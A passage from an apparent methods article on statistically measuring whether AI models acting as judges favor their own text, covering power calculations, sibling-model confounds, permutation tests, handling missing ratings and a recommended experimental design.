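| Models | Trials per cell | Trials in total | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.025 | 66% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 0.019 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 0.019 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.016 | 92% |

Eight models with 200 trials per cell give a standard error as low as five models with 3,000, using about a sixth as many trials in total. Even with unlimited trials, five models could not get the standard error below 0.0185.

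Adding models helps much less if the question is whether one particular model favors itself. If noise is equally large in every cell, the variance of one model's self term is the variance of a cell multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{2k-3}{(k-1)(k-2)}$$

At 200 trials per cell, going from five to eight models lowers the standard error only from 0.062 to 0.056. Most of the uncertainty comes from the single cell in which the model rates itself, and adding other models doesn't add more of these cells for that model.

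### A smaller grid with a larger effect

Żatuchin found one other published grid suited to the same test. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 7B factual questions, each with one passage from Wikipedia and another written by one of the four models. The grid covers questions for which the Wikipedia passage alone led to the right answer and the model-written passage alone to a wrong one.

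Each cell is $(g-w)/(g+w)$, where $g$ is the share of answers that followed the model-written passage and $w$ is the share that followed Wikipedia. The own-model term is +0.148. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so this is about seven percentage points in the share of answers. None of the other 23 ways of assigning the four self labels gave a term as large, so *p* is 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest value this test can give. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.001 to 0.296.

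Several differences between the studies could explain the larger effect. One is that the four models are two pairs of siblings. Self cells average 0.595, sibling cells 0.555 and the rest 0.393, so most of the apparent preference for a model's own text extends to its sibling's.

Żatuchin suggests another explanation, that a model may follow a passage it wrote because it agrees with the content and not because it prefers its own text. Such a passage usually restates what the model already believes. In Laurito and colleagues' data, both texts describe the same item. Tan and colleagues also ran a version that excluded questions where the model's answer from memory matched either passage. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, the average gap between following their own passages and following each other's fell only from 0.13 to 0.115. Prior belief therefore seems to explain little of the gap for these two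 models, though an answer from memory is an imperfect measure of belief.

Which questions are used may also matter. Tan and colleagues selected questions separately for each pair of models, so two cells can differ because they contain different questions. Subtracting row and column effects doesn't correct for this. Laurito and colleagues used the same items throughout each grid.

### Whether AI judges are a random sample

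AI models fit poorly with the assumption that raters are independent draws from a population, because a few developers make most of the leading models and models from the same developer are alike. In a test with five open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how widely the judges spread their scores.

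A grid with many sibling models contains less independent information than its size suggests. If eight models come in pairs from four developers, and siblings' self terms have a correlation of 0.5, the eight provide as much information about the average self term as 8/(1 + 0.5), or about 5.3, independent models.

Estimates also depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of a ranking can't exceed target variance divided by the sum of target and relationship variance. For MT-Bench, Anand estimated this limit at 0.60 with all nine judges, but at 0.80 without an outdated judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate. Estimates from few models can also be very uncertain. In Kishore's simulated example with three models, the estimated variance in harshness was 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

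Treating the models as fixed makes sense when the conclusion concerns only those models, such as which of five available judges to use or how to correct a leaderboard with a known panel. Zhu and colleagues treat their panel this way. In Kishore's example, the reliability of scores averaged over three models and four wordings rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the models are treated as fixed, because their disagreements no longer count as error. The higher figure can't be used to predict how a different panel would score the same work.

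A claim about AI judges in general requires treating models as a random factor. The sample should cover many developers, and the analysis should allow for similarities among models from the same developer. Repeating the analysis with one developer left out at a time shows whether the result depends on a single developer's models. Even a broad sample of current models may not represent next year's models.

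### Significance tests for a single group

Psychologists who study many groups can test whether the variances, averaged across groups, differ from zero. Researchers comparing the leading AI models have only one group, and adding questions doesn't increase that number.

In the 1990s, Charles Bond and Brian Lashley worked out standard errors for the variances and covariances from a single round robin, making a *t* test possible. A test based on their work performed best overall in simulations comparing six methods. The older jackknife method, which recalculates the results with one member left out at a time, is so conservative that it often misses real effects. The *t* test treats the members as random draws, so for AI models it depends on the doubtful assumption above.

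A permutation test avoids that assumption, but siblings complicate it too. If models favor their whole family equally, ratings on the diagonal will still be higher than those in most other sets of cells, and a significant result may be mistaken for self-favoritism. A stricter test swaps self labels only between siblings, so it compares a model's judgment of its own work with its sibling's judgment of that work. With two models from each of four developers, there are only 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the labels, so *p* can't fall below 0.0625. With five developers there are 32, and the minimum is 0.031.

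### Missing cells

One common way to fill an empty cell is to use the average of its row mean and column mean. If A's rating of B were missing from Kenny's six-person grid, this method would put in 5.4, but A actually gave B a 4. The filled-in value would remove the evidence that A has an unusually low opinion of B.

Filling in many cells this way makes the estimate of relationship variance too low and the estimates of perceiver and target variance too high. In simulations that deleted cells at random, the bias was small with up to one missing cell in a group of four, four in a group of six, and eight in a group of eight. Researchers should never fill in a self cell from its row and column, because that replaces the rating they want to test with a guess.

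Bayesian and multilevel methods can handle missing ratings. Gill and Swartz treat each missing rating as an unknown with a range of plausible values. Kishore fits a mixed model by restricted maximum likelihood. Randomly deleting 3 percent of the ratings in the simulated example changed each variance by at most 0.001.

These methods can still give wrong results if the reason a score is missing is related to what the score would have been. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, it gave no valid choice in 142 of 500 trials and chose GPT-4's text in 70 percent of the rest. That share would be 50 percent if all the invalid trials counted as choices for the human text, and 79 percent if they all counted for GPT-4's. The share was 54 percent in an earlier run with 22 invalid trials and 66 percent in another earlier run with 94.

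### A recommended design

The following design is for measuring average self-favoritism in choices between a model's text and a fixed comparison text:

1. Decide whether the claim concerns these models or AI judges in general. Choosing afterward would allow the result to influence how the researcher treats the models.
2. Use two models from each of at least five developers, with all ten as both judges and authors. Five pairs are the minimum for the sibling-swap test to reach *p* < 0.05.
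3. Give every author the same 100 questions, collect one answer to each, and have every judge compare each answer with the fixed text in both orders. This gives 200 trials per cell and 20,000 in total. Because all judges read the same answers, an author's good or bad luck affects its target effect and not the pair effects.
4. Randomly assign four wordings of the instruction to the questions, with the same wording for every judge on a given question. This averages over wordings at no extra cost.
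5. On ten of the questions, collect a second answer and a second run of the original judgments, with response caching turned off. This adds 20 percent to the number of judgments and measures two kinds of noise that the main data can't separate.
6. Collect a second, independent set of answers from a few authors and enter it under a different label. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so the analysis should rarely find one. Anand did this with 12 systems and found a false difference in 2.5 percent of comparisons.
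7. Include some questions with checkable answers, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

Ten models give 92 percent power if the noise is similar to that in Laurito and colleagues' grids. A small pilot can show whether a new task needs more models.

The order of the analysis matters too:

1. Count missing and duplicate responses in every cell before looking at the results, since either could create a false pattern.
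2. Estimate the average, the perceiver effects and the target effects without the self cells, so that self-favoritism can't distort them.
3. Check whether some judges respond much more strongly than others to differences between authors. If they do, allow for this before interpreting the self terms, because it can look like self-favoritism.
4. Test the average own-model term with a family term in the equation and the sibling-swap test. This should come before tests of individual models, because ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time.
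5. Estimate the variances and reciprocities, then repeat the estimates with each developer left out in turn. With five developers, one company's models can easily dominate them.
6. Report each model's self term with its interval, and use the checkable questions to see whether models with high self terms also choose their own answers when those answers are wrong.
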